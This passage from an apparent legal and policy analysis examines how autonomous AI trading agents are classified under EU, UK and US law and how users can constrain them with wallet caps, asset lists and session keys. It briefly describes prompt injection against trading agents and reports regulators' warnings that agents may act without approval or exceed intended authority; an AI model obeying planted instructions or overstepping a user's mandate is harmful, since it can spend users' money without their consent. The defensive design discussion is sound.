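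The broker can reply that a copy-trading firm converts signals into orders, whereas the agent sends it complete orders on the user's authority. ESMA's briefing partly supports this reply. In one of its examples, a firm that collects signals and automatically sends orders to a second firm is providing portfolio management, and the second firm only executes the orders. In another, a client sees a trade on social media and orders it from a broker, which is probably also only executing. This example helps the broker less than it seems to, because the client personally decides to place the order, while the user of the wallet was asleep.

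A broker that supplies the agent itself has a much weaker claim to be only executing orders. ESMA considers it "highly unlikely" that a firm is only executing if it provides the whole copy-trading service and has a direct link to the copied traders. By the same reasoning, a European broker whose own agent pursued an open-ended goal without asking the user to approve trades would probably need authorisation as a portfolio manager. The broker would fall outside that category if the user approved each trade, which is the default in Robinhood's in-app agent.

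If the broker is like the second firm in ESMA's example, the developer looks like the first, because its model selects the trade and its servers may also be running the agent and sending the orders at 3 a.m. But the first firm is in the business of supplying trades to clients. The developer of a general-purpose model sells a subscription that people also use for recipes and homework, and it may never have agreed to manage anyone's portfolio. ESMA first asks whether a firm has an agreed mandate with the client that gives it discretion. The user typed an eight-word instruction into the developer's app, but a court might hesitate to find such a mandate in that instruction and the app's standard terms.

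The FCA makes a similar distinction in its guidance on trading venues. A company that provides a phone network or a chatroom doesn't operate a trading system merely because its customers trade over it. The FCA considers who the system is meant for and who uses it, whether the company designed it for trading, and whether the company's pay depends on the trading. The guidance concerns a different activity, but the same factors would distinguish a general-purpose chatbot from an agent whose developer advertises it as a trader and takes a share of the profits. That developer would find it hard to deny that it manages portfolios.

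There may also be no manager. A user who downloads an open model, runs it at home and connects it to a broker is using software to manage their own money, but the British regulated activity of managing investments concerns assets that belong to another person. Under the content test, the agent still chose the investment, but licensing rules apply only if a business made that choice for a client.

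The FCA's position on advice from general-purpose models supports the same conclusion. According to Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the regulator's published view is that people who use such models are not receiving regulated financial advice. Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, thinks this view "deserves serious scrutiny". The FCA's view is about advice, so it doesn't settle the position of a model that also places the order.

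Under the existing guidance, an arrangement is naturally classified as portfolio management when one firm both supplies the agent and executes its trades, or when a developer sells an agent specifically to invest people's money. An independent broker that receives orders from a model the user supplies has a good argument that it is only executing them. The classification is least certain for the developer of a general-purpose model. If neither that developer nor the broker counts as a portfolio manager, the user has something that works like a managed portfolio without any firm being treated as its manager.

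### What the firm would owe the user

The classification determines how much a firm must know about the user before it trades. The table lists the main MiFID II duties, as ESMA describes them.

| Duty | Portfolio management | Investment advice | Transmission or execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the client | Suitability: aims, risk tolerance, finances, knowledge and experience | Suitability, with the same information | Appropriateness: knowledge and experience only, with exceptions |
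| Information on costs | Before the service starts, with no notice for each investment decision | Before the advice | Generally before each transaction |
| Report or warning | Periodic reports | A statement before the trade explaining why the advice suits the client | A warning if the product is not appropriate |

A suitability check would supply much of what "seize the best opportunities" leaves out. The firm would have to ask how much risk the user could accept and whether the user could afford to lose the money. The answers should reveal that part of the money was for next month's rent. The firm would also need a clearer mandate than the eight-word instruction, which specifies neither the types of assets nor the risks involved. ESMA suggests that supervisors ask whether a copy-trading mandate specifies both, including the risk that the client won't be able to sell quickly.

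The firm must also keep the trades within the mandate afterwards. In copy trading, the copied trader doesn't know the results of the followers' suitability checks, so ESMA expects the firm to evaluate the trader's activity and set limits on it. It also expects the firm to prevent automatic copying if the trader switches to investments that don't suit the client. An AI agent poses the same problem when a platform that offered only shares adds crypto. A firm could give the agent the user's risk profile, which is more than most copied traders receive, but it would still have to check that the trades matched the profile.

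An execution-only broker has to find out much less about the user. It would normally check whether the user knew enough to understand the product, and warn the user if not. It is unclear how that warning should work when software places the order. If the broker sends the warning to the agent while the user is asleep and the agent goes ahead, the user has not seen it. Since the warning is meant to help a person decide whether to go ahead, a broker would be unwise to treat the agent's reply as the user's.

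For crypto-assets, ESMA's 2025 answer settles only the type of service. The provider's duties come from MiCA, which has its own suitability rules for portfolio managers.

### Algorithmic trading is a separate category

MiFID II also regulates algorithmic trading, but the definition concerns how a firm produces its orders and doesn't cover everything an AI agent does. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), it covers trading in financial instruments in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order. It excludes software that only routes orders to a venue or processes trades after they are complete.

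Algorithmic trading and portfolio management overlap, but neither implies the other. A program that buys $100 of ROAR after each 2% fall determines when to send an order, so it can count as algorithmic trading even though the user made the investment decision. A human manager who chooses shares for clients and phones in the orders provides portfolio management without an algorithm. An agent that pursues an open goal for a firm's clients would usually fall into both categories. The definition of algorithmic trading, like Aristidou's similar criterion, is too broad to show whose decision a trade was.

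In February 2026, ESMA published a briefing to help national regulators supervise algorithmic trading more consistently (ESMA, 2026). It covers the checks a firm runs before an order reaches the market, the testing of algorithms, internal governance, and the use of systems from outside suppliers, and it has a section on AI. The part on outside suppliers matters to any firm that runs client accounts on another company's model. The briefing is not binding, and national regulators don't have to explain departures from it, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors want.

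Algorithmic-trading controls address different dangers from a suitability check. A check before the order might stop an agent from mistakenly buying $200,000 of a share instead of $2,000. It would not stop a correctly entered $2,000 order for a volatile share, even if the user needed the money for rent. The algorithmic-trading duties also fall on investment firms, and an individual investing their own savings is not normally one.

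### What British regulators have said about agents that invest

Mills's review, published in July 2026, describes how a person's role changes as AI does more. At the lower levels, people use AI as a tool, work alongside it or receive its recommendations. At the fourth level, the AI prepares an action and the person approves it. At the fifth, the AI acts continuously within limits and the person only observes. The copy-trading rulings place the boundary of portfolio management between the fourth and fifth levels, and the wallet's owner is at the fifth.

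Mills considers the British framework broadly sound because it regulates activities, whoever carries them out, and so applies to a technology company as it does to a bank. But Mills expects the framework to come under strain as AI becomes more autonomous. The review warns that, at the fifth level, the companies with the most influence over people's finances could be outside the FCA's reach, and autonomous financial management could take place without the rules on advice. A general-purpose model connected to an execution-only broker leaves the same gap.

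This gap could affect many people. In research for the review, about 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and one in five British adults were open to AI making decisions for them. Many did not realise that they might have no formal route to compensation.

Mills recommended that the FCA consider a review of general-purpose models within three to six months (between October 2026 and January 2027). The review would examine how the "by way of business" test applies to these models and when conversation becomes advice or arranging a trade. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to change the law, or change nothing. Mills also proposed minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including a mandate that a firm can verify, with a stated scope, limits and a way to revoke it. A standard mandate of this kind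 would help to show that the user had authorised a trade but not that the user had chosen it, so it could not by itself stop the service from counting as portfolio management.

In November 2026, the FCA published its expectations of companies in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), technology companies must work out whether their products involve activities that need authorisation, and must check again when they add functions. For example, an app that starts by displaying financial information may need authorisation once it can also act on that information. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions rather than only provide information. Under this wording,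 as under the content test, the agent makes the decision, but each company is left to judge which of its activities are regulated. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with technology companies and financial firms.

The FCA's advice to consumers is less helpful for classification. Business Quarter reports that it describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. Both can protect the user, and *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits. But under the FCA's own copy-trading guidance, the two methods can lead to different services. If a firm runs the agent, a user who approves every share purchase is probably receiving investment advice, while a user who sets a $2,000 limit and lets the agent trade without further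 approval is receiving portfolio management.

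## Classifying the arrangement under United States law

European and British regulators mainly ask whether a firm has discretion over a client's investments. Under American law, several separate tests apply to the same trade, so a company can be a broker without being an adviser, or an adviser without any power to trade.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates markets in securities, such as shares and bonds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price set now. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision.

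| Question | Source of law | What makes the answer yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone an investment adviser? | Investment Advisers Act of 1940 | Advising others about securities, for pay, as a business |
| Is someone a broker? | Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | Effecting securities transactions for others, as a business |
| Is someone a commodity trading adviser? | Commodity Exchange Act | Advising others about trading futures, for pay or profit, as a business |
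| Does a broker have discretion over the account? | FINRA Rule 3260 | Choosing more than the time or price of a definite order |

### Adviser, broker or commodity adviser

The Advisers Act covers advice about the value of securities and about whether to buy or sell them. It also covers managers who trade for clients without consulting them, because courts have treated choosing a client's investments as a form of advising. Whether the Act covers the developer of a general-purpose model is uncertain, as it is under European law, because the developer may not be in the business of advising on investments. There is little doubt about a developer that sells its agent as a stock picker.

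The Act excludes a broker whose advice is solely incidental to its work as a broker and who receives no special compensation for it. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC said that unlimited discretion over an account is more than incidental, while temporary or limited discretion may not be. Its examples of limited discretion include choosing the time or price of a trade, and buying a type of security within specific parameters set by the customer. A broker's own agent might fit that last example if the customer named an industry and a maximum size for each purchase, but an instruction to "seize the best opportunities" sets no such parameters.

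Robinhood's broker-dealer is a broker because it carries out customers' orders. The developer might be one too, if sending a complete order from its own servers counts as effecting the transaction. Regulators and courts also consider whether a company is paid for each trade, handles customers' money or solicits investors. Charging a flat monthly subscription makes the developer look less like a broker.

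SEC staff issued a statement in April 2026 on broker registration for certain interfaces that people use to prepare transactions. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) proposed that the SEC further consider the issues the statement raised, possibly by making rules. The agent that bought the 3 a.m. token is closer to a broker than an interface that only prepares a transaction, because the agent also sent the order instead of leaving that to the user.

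The US Exchange Act also defines investment discretion, and its definition comes close to the content test. A person has investment discretion over an account if they have authority to determine what it buys or sells, or if they make those decisions "even though some other person may have responsibility" for them. Congress therefore recognised that one person can make an investment decision while another answers for it, which is one way to reconcile Robinhood's two statements about who decides. The definition mainly serves other rules, such as the reporting duties of large investment managers, so a person who meets it doesn't need a licence for that reason alone. It also applies only to persons, so a company or an individual would have to hold the discretion that the software appears to use.

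The type of asset matters more in the United States than in the EU. The Advisers Act and the definition of a broker apply to securities, and whether a crypto token is a security depends largely on how its issuer sold it. If the 3 a.m. token is not a security, and the agent bought it outright and without borrowing, the purchase may fall outside all four questions. In the EU, the same purchase could count as portfolio management under MiCA. Atkins has urged Congress to pass the CLARITY Act, a bill on crypto market regulation. The rest of this section assumes that the agent buys shares or other securities, except where it discusses futures.

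### Rule 3260 and the definite order

FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* applies when a brokerage firm or its representative chooses trades for a customer. The customer must first authorise a "stated individual or individuals" in writing, and the firm must accept the account in writing. The firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account frequently. It must not trade excessively, in size or frequency, given the customer's resources and the character of the account.

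These requirements do not apply when the customer orders a definite amount of a specified security and leaves only the time or price to the broker. That authority ends with the business day on which the customer gave it, unless the customer extends it in a signed and dated written instruction. This limit is looser for institutional accounts. The firm must note any use of the authority on the order ticket.

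The user who asked for $2,000 of Ford stock this month "when the price looks good" named the security and the amount, so a broker who took the order would have discretion only over time and price. That discretion would expire at the end of that day without a signed and dated instruction extending it. The limit is sensible because a long wait for a better price can change what the customer ends up owning.

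The next table shows how the rule would apply to the instructions classified earlier under European and British law if the agent were a broker taking the user's instruction.

| Instruction | Definite amount of a specified security? | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Buy $100 of ROAR whenever it closes 2% below the previous close | Yes | At most time and price |
| Rebalance to 20% ROAR and 80% HMNI on the first Monday of each month | Yes, once the day's prices are known | At most time and price |
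| Keep the portfolio near 20% ROAR and 80% HMNI | Securities yes, amount no | Probably full |
| "Seize the best opportunities" | No | Full |
| The same, but stop after losing $1,000 | No | Full |
| The same, with ten minutes to object to each trade | No | Probably full |
| The same, with per-trade approval | Yes, once the user confirms | None |

The one-day limit matters for the first two instructions because they can run for years. If the agent chooses the minute of each purchase, it is using time discretion that the user gave long before. A broker doing the same would need the signed and dated instruction, unless it fixed the time of each purchase, for instance at the next market opening.

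A rebalancing target without a date was the uncertain case in Europe. It is clearer under Rule 3260 that such an instruction falls outside the exception, which requires a definite amount, because the amount sold depends on when the agent trades. In the earlier example, an agent that rebalanced at once sold $1,600 of ROAR, and one that waited sold none.

The rule lets a firm treat silence as consent when it moves customers in bulk from one money market fund (a low-risk fund that holds short-term debt) to another, for example after a merger. Even then, the firm must send customers a comparison of fees and a prospectus, and wait at least 30 days. FINRA is therefore unlikely to accept a user's silence as an order for a volatile share when the user had only ten minutes to object at 3 a.m.

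Rule 3260 applies here only by analogy, because it binds FINRA's member firms and their representatives, not users or, generally, the companies that make AI models. Customers have long been able to let a spouse or an outside adviser trade in their brokerage accounts without giving the broker discretion. Robinhood can argue that a user who connects an outside agent has done the same thing. The comparison is imperfect because a spouse or an adviser, unlike an AI agent, is a person who can hold authority and answer for its use, and an adviser usually needs to register.

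A brokerage firm that gave its own agent discretion would have difficulty complying with the rule, which is suited to a human broker who places a manageable number of trades. The customer has to authorise a stated individual, and a language model is not one. The firm could name an employee, but the software would then be using that employee's authority. Prompt written approval of each order would also be burdensome, because an agent that placed one order every minute of the regular American trading day would place 390 a day for a single account.

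### A newsletter is not a personal adviser

Rule 3260 and the definition of a broker do not determine whether the company behind a model is an investment adviser. The leading case on the limits of that term, Lowe v. SEC, concerned a newsletter publisher with a criminal record.

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration. He had been convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's funds and stealing from a bank. The company kept publishing newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop it. The main newsletter combined market commentary with recommendations to buy, sell or hold particular shares and bullion, and had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers.

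The Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Lowe's newsletters fit this exclusion despite his criminal record. The newsletters were sold to the public on the open market and did not offer advice "attuned to any specific portfolio" or to a client's particular needs. Recommending specific securities did not make the advice personal. Because it read the Act this way, the majority did not have to decide whether a licensing requirement for newsletters would violate the First Amendment.

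Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial court barred the defendants from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and they did not challenge the ban on a hotline for personalised advice in the Supreme Court. Discussing a $10,000 account with an AI agent is closer to calling the hotline than to reading the newsletter, because the agent may have access to the user's balance, holdings and past trades before it recommends anything.

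A model's advice does not become impersonal just because many users get the same pick, any more than a broker becomes a newspaper by giving every caller the same tip. A developer could argue that such advice is impersonal in practice, and the rush into one token in Barton and colleagues' study of trading vaults gives that argument some support. But each vault traded on its own user's settings, and none of the users had subscribed to a publication.

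*Lowe* protects some of the sources an agent relies on. If an agent buys a share that a public newsletter recommends, the publisher's advice is still impersonal, and the publisher knows nothing about the user. The publisher is in a similar position to the stranger whose public wallet the agent copied. If anyone has become the user's adviser, it is more likely the company that supplied an agent to select and act on such recommendations.

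### Software that customers were told to obey

After Lowe, another case concerned trading software sold by Anthony Vartuli's company, AVCO. The company began selling its trading system, Recurrence, in 1989, first as books and then as a computer program. One version cost $4,500. Customers fed live prices of Swiss franc futures, or yen futures in the last version, into the program, which signaled when to buy, when to sell and where to take profits. AVCO also supplied a list of brokers who would trade on the signals for customers who did not want to place each order themselves.

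AVCO told customers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing" and claimed in one advertisement that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704. It did not disclose in its advertisements that such claims came from simulated trades, and people who traded on the signals lost substantial sums. The CFTC sued AVCO for fraud and for failing to register as a commodity trading adviser.

Vartuli relied on *Lowe* to argue that a software publisher was not an adviser. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli*, Sack (2000), writing for a federal appeals court in New York, rejected the argument because *Lowe* interpreted a different statute. The Commodity Exchange Act excludes publishers only if their advice is solely incidental to their business, and selling the Recurrence software was AVCO's main business. The signals also did not count as regular publication, because they appeared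 when the market moved. On that point Sack followed Higginbotham (2000), who had written for another appeals court seven months earlier and upheld a finding of liability against the sellers of similar software.

Vartuli also argued that requiring registration would violate the right to free speech. Sack accepted that computer output can be protected speech, and that there is a heavy presumption against requiring a licence to speak. But AVCO had sold an automatic system whose customer was "expected to make no decision of his or her own". The words "buy" and "sell" worked like a command that starts or stops a machine. For First Amendment purposes, Sack saw no material difference between Recurrence and a system whose signals triggered trades electronically, so it was irrelevant that a person carried the signal from the screen to the broker.

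An AI agent that trades by itself corresponds to the electronic system in Sack's comparison. A company that sells such an agent to trade futures will therefore struggle to argue that the agent's orders are speech, and it will probably have to register as a commodity trading adviser. The court's reasoning carries a little less weight than its result, because one of the three judges agreed only with the result on these points and thought the court should avoid the constitutional questions.

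The ruling also bears on approvals that a user gives without reading. Under the European test, a tap on "yes" is enough to make the decision the client's. Many of Recurrence's customers did more, calling a broker and dictating the order, yet Sack described the customer AVCO had in mind as an "automaton". The court was deciding questions of speech and registration, so its ruling doesn't mean that such a customer has handed over discretion under Rule 3260. But it suggests that a seller who tells customers to approve everything can't rely on their approvals to avoid registration.

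Sack's reasoning depended on how AVCO had sold and marketed the program. Some buyers had doubtless used Recurrence only as a source of information, and its signals to them might well have been protected speech. The appeals court therefore ordered the trial judge to narrow the injunction to systems for automatic trading. This distinction helps the developer of a general-purpose model, who doesn't tell subscribers to follow the model's stock picks, but not a company that advertises an agent by promising that users can leave it to trade overnight.

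The case is also a limited guide to AI agents for two other reasons. Some of the anti-fraud provisions protect only clients, and Sack noted that nobody would ordinarily call the buyer of a program the seller's "client". He left the trial judge to decide the point if Vartuli had raised it there. It could be just as doubtful whether a person who pays for a chatbot is a client. Sack also suspected that Recurrence's advice was impersonal, because AVCO had learned nothing about each customer's needs or resources. That didn't matter under the Commodity Exchange Act, but *Lowe* makes it important under the Advisers Act. Advice from an agent that reads the user's portfolio before it trades is harder to call impersonal than advice from either Recurrence or Lowe's newsletter.

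Finally, AVCO supplied the rules Recurrence used to choose its signals, whereas a language model's choice is harder to trace to anyone. That difference may matter less for registration than for blame, because a company that sells a trading agent is in the business of supplying the agent's picks, even if no one there could have predicted them.

### Three products, three answers

Three current products divide the roles of broker, adviser and decision-maker differently. The user can connect an outside agent to Robinhood, use Robinhood's own agent in its app, or use Coinbase Advisor, which the crypto exchange Coinbase launched in June 2026.

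| | Outside agent on Robinhood | Robinhood's own agent | Coinbase Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the agent? | A developer the user chooses | Robinhood, using another company's model | Coinbase |
| Must the user confirm each trade? | Depends on the settings | Yes, unless the user turns approval off | Yes |
| Does the supplier accept the role of adviser? | Depends on the developer, but Robinhood does not | No | Yes |
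| Who has discretion if nobody asks the user? | Unclear | Arguably Robinhood | The question doesn't arise |

When the agent comes from an outside developer, Robinhood has a good argument that it is only a broker, which leaves the developer as the possible adviser. If the developer sells a general-purpose model, it can deny that role too. A user who types "seize the best opportunities" may then have an agent with full discretion, a registered broker that disclaims any part in choosing the trades, and no registered adviser.

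Robinhood can less easily describe its own agent as someone else's. In its agreement for employees who tested the agent before release, the company denied that the agent was an investment adviser or that its trades were recommendations. It argued that the agent carries out strategies that the user configures and authorises, and that the agent's output comes from another company's language model (Anthropic's, during the test), which Robinhood neither developed nor trained. The terms that customers accept may differ.

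The first reason works for a user who has written a fixed rule, but works badly when the user has set an open goal and configured almost nothing. The second reason shows that Robinhood didn't write the model's output, but an advisory firm that bought its stock picks from a research company would still be advising its clients. Robinhood also supplies the tools, memory and interface, and operates the service under its own name.

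Under the same agreement, testers could create automations that ran as often as every minute and could place trades each time. With approval turned off, the automations kept running until the tester paused or deleted them. The agreement included a warning that testers might not see quotes, disclosures or confirmations normally shown when placing a trade, including any required by law. It also included a waiver of claims based on not seeing them, as far as the law allowed.

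That qualification matters because both the Exchange Act and the Advisers Act void contract terms that waive compliance with them. A supplier therefore can't settle whether it is an adviser by stating that its agent is not one. Regulators and courts look at what the company does. If the user turns approval off and gives Robinhood's agent an open goal, there is a stronger case that a broker has taken discretion than there would be with any outside agent. Robinhood would then have to explain how the arrangement satisfies Rule 3260 and why its advice is still incidental to its work as a broker. If the user confirms each trade, neither problem arises in the same form, but the proposals may still count as recommendations, and SEC rules require brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade.

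Coinbase Advisor operates as a registered investment adviser, and the customer must confirm each trade. American law allows this combination because the duty to register depends on giving advice for pay and does not require discretion. An adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty to serve their interests and deal openly with conflicts, even when they make the final decision. That duty still applies if a customer approves every proposal without reading it. European suitability rules for advice have a similar effect.

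Among the three products, a customer who lets an outside agent trade alone may have no registered adviser, although a customer who confirms every trade has one. The first customer usually needs protection more, having no chance to refuse a bad trade. This happens because the law regulates companies that accept or perform a particular role, and with an outside agent, several companies each perform part of that role and can say that another is responsible.

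### What regulators have said, and what they have not answered

Statutes, FINRA rules and court judgments are law in force. Speeches, blog posts and staff statements can show how a regulator is likely to use its powers, but they don't have the force of law. American regulators have so far said a good deal about AI in finance but little about whether an agent's trade is the user's decision or the agent's.

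FINRA first published its observations in a post that InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported on 27 January. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert described six types of agent that brokerage firms had begun to explore. One is the "trade execution agent", which analyses the market, generates strategies and makes trades. The name is misleading because an agent that generates the strategy does much more than execute it. The label alone is therefore no basis for treating the agent as having only the time and price discretion that Rule 3260 exempts.

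Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, also warned that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority the user intended, and that their many steps of reasoning can make a result hard to trace. The post creates no new requirements and does not reinterpret existing ones. It reminds firms that existing rules still apply when they use AI in their business. That covers a firm's own agent, but it is less clear whether a firm "uses" an agent that its customer has connected.

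Atkins's speech in May leaves a similar gap. Speaking for himself and not for the SEC, he told technologists that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and must tell investors how they use those tools, but that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. He acknowledged that opaque models make it harder to understand "how decisions are reached and by whom". He also proposed clearer guidance on how the Advisers Act applies to crypto vaults, which are programs that use people's assets to earn returns on a blockchain.

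In June, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked about the part of the problem that the principle leaves open. The letter, dated 23 June and released by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), put 13 questions to Atkins and requested written answers by 31 July. Bill Foster and Brad Sherman led the group, and the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) named the six others who signed. Five of the questions bear directly on classification:

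- Did the SEC give any platform or developer formal approval, an exemption or guidance before agentic trading began?
- Does a customer's use of an outside agent change or remove any of the broker's duties?
- When would an agent or its developer have to register as a broker, dealer, investment adviser or associated person?
- Must agents, or those who provide or control them, act in the user's best interest or accept fiduciary duties?
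- Does the SEC have enough authority already, or does Congress need to legislate?

Other questions covered developers' liability, the sale of customers' data, and the risk that many similar agents will make the same trades at once. The lawmakers also urged the SEC to revisit a proposal, issued in 2023 and withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology. They didn't take a firm position on whose decision a trade is. They described AI companies' systems as "making or enabling" investment decisions for retail investors, and those two verbs could lead to quite different classifications.

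The SEC does not appear to have answered in public, though it may have replied privately. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the technology blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported no reply as of 13 August, two weeks after the deadline, and none seems to have come to light since. The post noted that the letter was a request without legal force, and that agencies often answer members of the minority party late, privately or never. It also identified the weak point in Atkins's principle, which is that it is unclear who "deployed" the tool if the broker provides the account, a developer provides the model and the customer connects the two.

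The SEC returned to AI on 9 November with a public roundtable, listed on its *Latest Press Releases* page as "Machine-Understandable Data in the Age of Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI. Alois (2026), in *SEC And AI*, reported plans for one panel on how the market uses the technology and another on its risks, its costs and what the SEC should consider to make it easier to use. Neither panel was announced as being about agentic trading. At the time of the event, Atkins called the technology an extraordinary opportunity to make markets more efficient but warned that it depends on the integrity of its inputs, according to Bulusu (2026), in *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*. Better data might improve an agent's choice of shares, but it would not determine whether the agent's supplier needs to register as an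 adviser.

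## Setting limits, approvals and records before the agent trades

A user can add limits to the instruction "seize the best opportunities" to reduce the agent's discretion without writing every order. The user can also require approval for some trades and keep a record of what the agent read and did. The user has to set these up before the 3 a.m. purchase, because a platform can't refuse an order it has already filled and unsaved data can't be recovered.

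### What each limit takes away

| Limit | What the agent can no longer do | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Separately funded account | Trade with the user's other money | Everything inside the account |
| List of permitted assets | Buy anything off the list | Which listed asset to buy, when and how much |
| Cap per trade | Place one large order | The asset, and how many smaller orders to place |
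| Cap per day | Invest the whole balance at once | What to buy each day |
| Expiry date | Trade after that date | Every trade before it, and so what the user is left holding |
| Stop switch | Trade after someone uses it | Everything until then |

A separate account limits the money at risk if it doesn't refill automatically from a bank account, but it may not limit what the agent can read.

A list of permitted assets is the only limit in the table that directly narrows what the agent can buy. On a blockchain the list has to be exact, because anyone can create a token with a familiar name. Some agent wallets restrict which contracts (programs on the blockchain) the agent may call. If the only permitted contract is a decentralised exchange, the agent may still be able to buy any token traded there, so the user should restrict the tokens as well.

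A cap on trade size, by contrast, limits how much the agent's decision can affect the result, but the decision is still the agent's. In the earlier example of eight tokens, the choice of token could change the result of a $2,000 trade by $1,800. A $500 cap reduces that to $450, but the agent still picks from the same eight tokens.

An expiry date ends the agent's authority to trade but leaves any holdings in place. If the agent buys the token on the last evening, the user is left with a volatile holding that no one is managing. The mandate should therefore state whether the agent must sell the token before the expiry date.

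The user and the provider also need to be clear about what a stop switch does, since stopping new trades, cancelling orders already sent and selling existing holdings are three different actions. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time, and a sleeping user can't press a switch. An automatic stop after a $1,000 loss would help, but the account could still lose more than that. If the agent has $5,000 in a token that halves in price between two checks, the account is down $2,500 before the stop takes effect.

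### Two caps on a $10,000 wallet

Suppose the user keeps the eight-word instruction but caps each trade at $500 and new purchases at $1,000 per day. The $2,000 order at 3 a.m. would fail. The agent could still place two $500 orders for the same token that night, and if the token halved by morning, the user would lose $500 instead of $1,000. The agent could also buy more of the token the next night, so the user would need a third cap to limit the total held in any one asset.

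| End of day | Most the agent can have invested | Loss if everything it bought halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The agent can commit the whole wallet in ten days, with as few as 20 orders. The caps slow this down and give the user nine mornings to notice and intervene, but they don't limit the total loss. The loss is limited to the $10,000 the user put in only if the agent can't borrow or make trades that can lose more than they cost, such as bets on falling prices. If the account allowed the agent to borrow another $10,000, the same caps would let it hold $20,000 of assets after 20 days. A 60% fall would then leave $8,000 of assets against a $10,000 debt, for a total loss of $12,000, unless the broker sold the holdings before they fell that far.

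Once the money is fully invested, the agent can keep selling and rebuying. If each sale and repurchase costs 1% in fees and price differences, $1,000 of purchases a day costs $10 a day, or $1,000 after 100 days, even if prices never fall. A limit on the number of trades or on total fees would limit these costs. But the daily cap should not count sales, or the agent would need ten days to sell a falling $10,000 portfolio.

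The effect of a daily cap also depends on how a day is defined. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend $1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $1,000 two minutes later. The wallet described in Starknet Agentic's *Agent Account* avoids this by counting spending over a rolling 24 hours. But it applies a separate cap to each token and each key, so a user who holds two dollar-backed tokens and sets a $1,000 cap on each has allowed the agent to spend $2,000 a day.

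### Limits in the prompt and limits in the wallet

The user could write "never spend more than $500 on one trade" in the prompt, or set a $500 cap in the wallet. The model has to interpret the prompt. If the agent buys $300 of a token and another $300 a minute later, the user would probably call that one $600 trade, but the model might treat it as two. The model might also get the arithmetic wrong, or produce an order that ignores the limit after a long conversation. The wallet cap is ordinary code that rejects any order over $500. It would also allow both $300 orders, but because it always does so, the user can see the gap in advance and close it with a daily cap.

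Limits in a prompt are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes Google's payment system for agents (AP2), assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this. It classes every language model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do the checking. QuillAudits, a blockchain security firm, likewise argues that the wallet or its contract must enforce the limits, because the agent is the part attackers are most likely to manipulate. The firm has a commercial interest in wallet security, but its argument is sound.

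Code can check an amount, a date or a name on a list, but not whether a purchase suits someone who needs the money for rent. Gong therefore recommends keeping hard limits as close to the wallet as possible and leaving questions of interpretation to a separate layer, with logs, warning thresholds and referral to a person. Gong adds that rules written onto a public blockchain can be rigid, expensive and more visible than an institution would like. The wallet's owner could enforce the caps and the asset list in code, and put "avoid anything I couldn't sell within a week" in the prompt. The enforced limits should be tight enough that the user could bear the loss if the agent ignored the prompt completely.

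### A temporary key with restricted powers

Instead of a wallet's main signing key, the user can give the agent a session key, a temporary key that works only within set limits. One way to request such powers is ERC-7715, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain that Isailovic, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7715*, proposed. The crypto wallet MetaMask has built a version of it. A typical arrangement works as follows:

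1. The user keeps the money in a smart account, a wallet whose rules are in a program on the blockchain. The main key stays out of the agent's reach.
2. The agent's software creates a second account with its own key. In MetaMask's example, this account holds no tokens and exists only to request and use permissions.
3. The software asks the wallet for a permission. Under MetaMask's *Wallet Client actions reference*, the request must name the blockchain, the type of permission and the time at which it expires.
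4. The user grants or refuses the request. Ethereum's text of the standard includes a setting for whether the wallet may grant less than the software asked for.
5. When the agent wants to trade, it signs with the temporary key. Rules in the smart contracts, which MetaMask's *Delegation Toolkit documentation* calls caveats, decide whether the transaction goes through.
6. When the permission expires, the account stops accepting that key's signatures. Some wallets, including Starknet Agentic's, also let the owner cancel every temporary key at once.

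*What is a Session Key?*, a glossary entry from PolicyLayer, a company that sells spending controls, gives the example of a key that can only transfer USDC, a dollar-backed token, to approved addresses, at up to $500 per transaction for four hours. The example includes no limit on the total, so twenty $500 transfers could empty a $10,000 wallet well within the four hours, although only into the approved addresses. Adding a cap on the total would limit how much could be lost.

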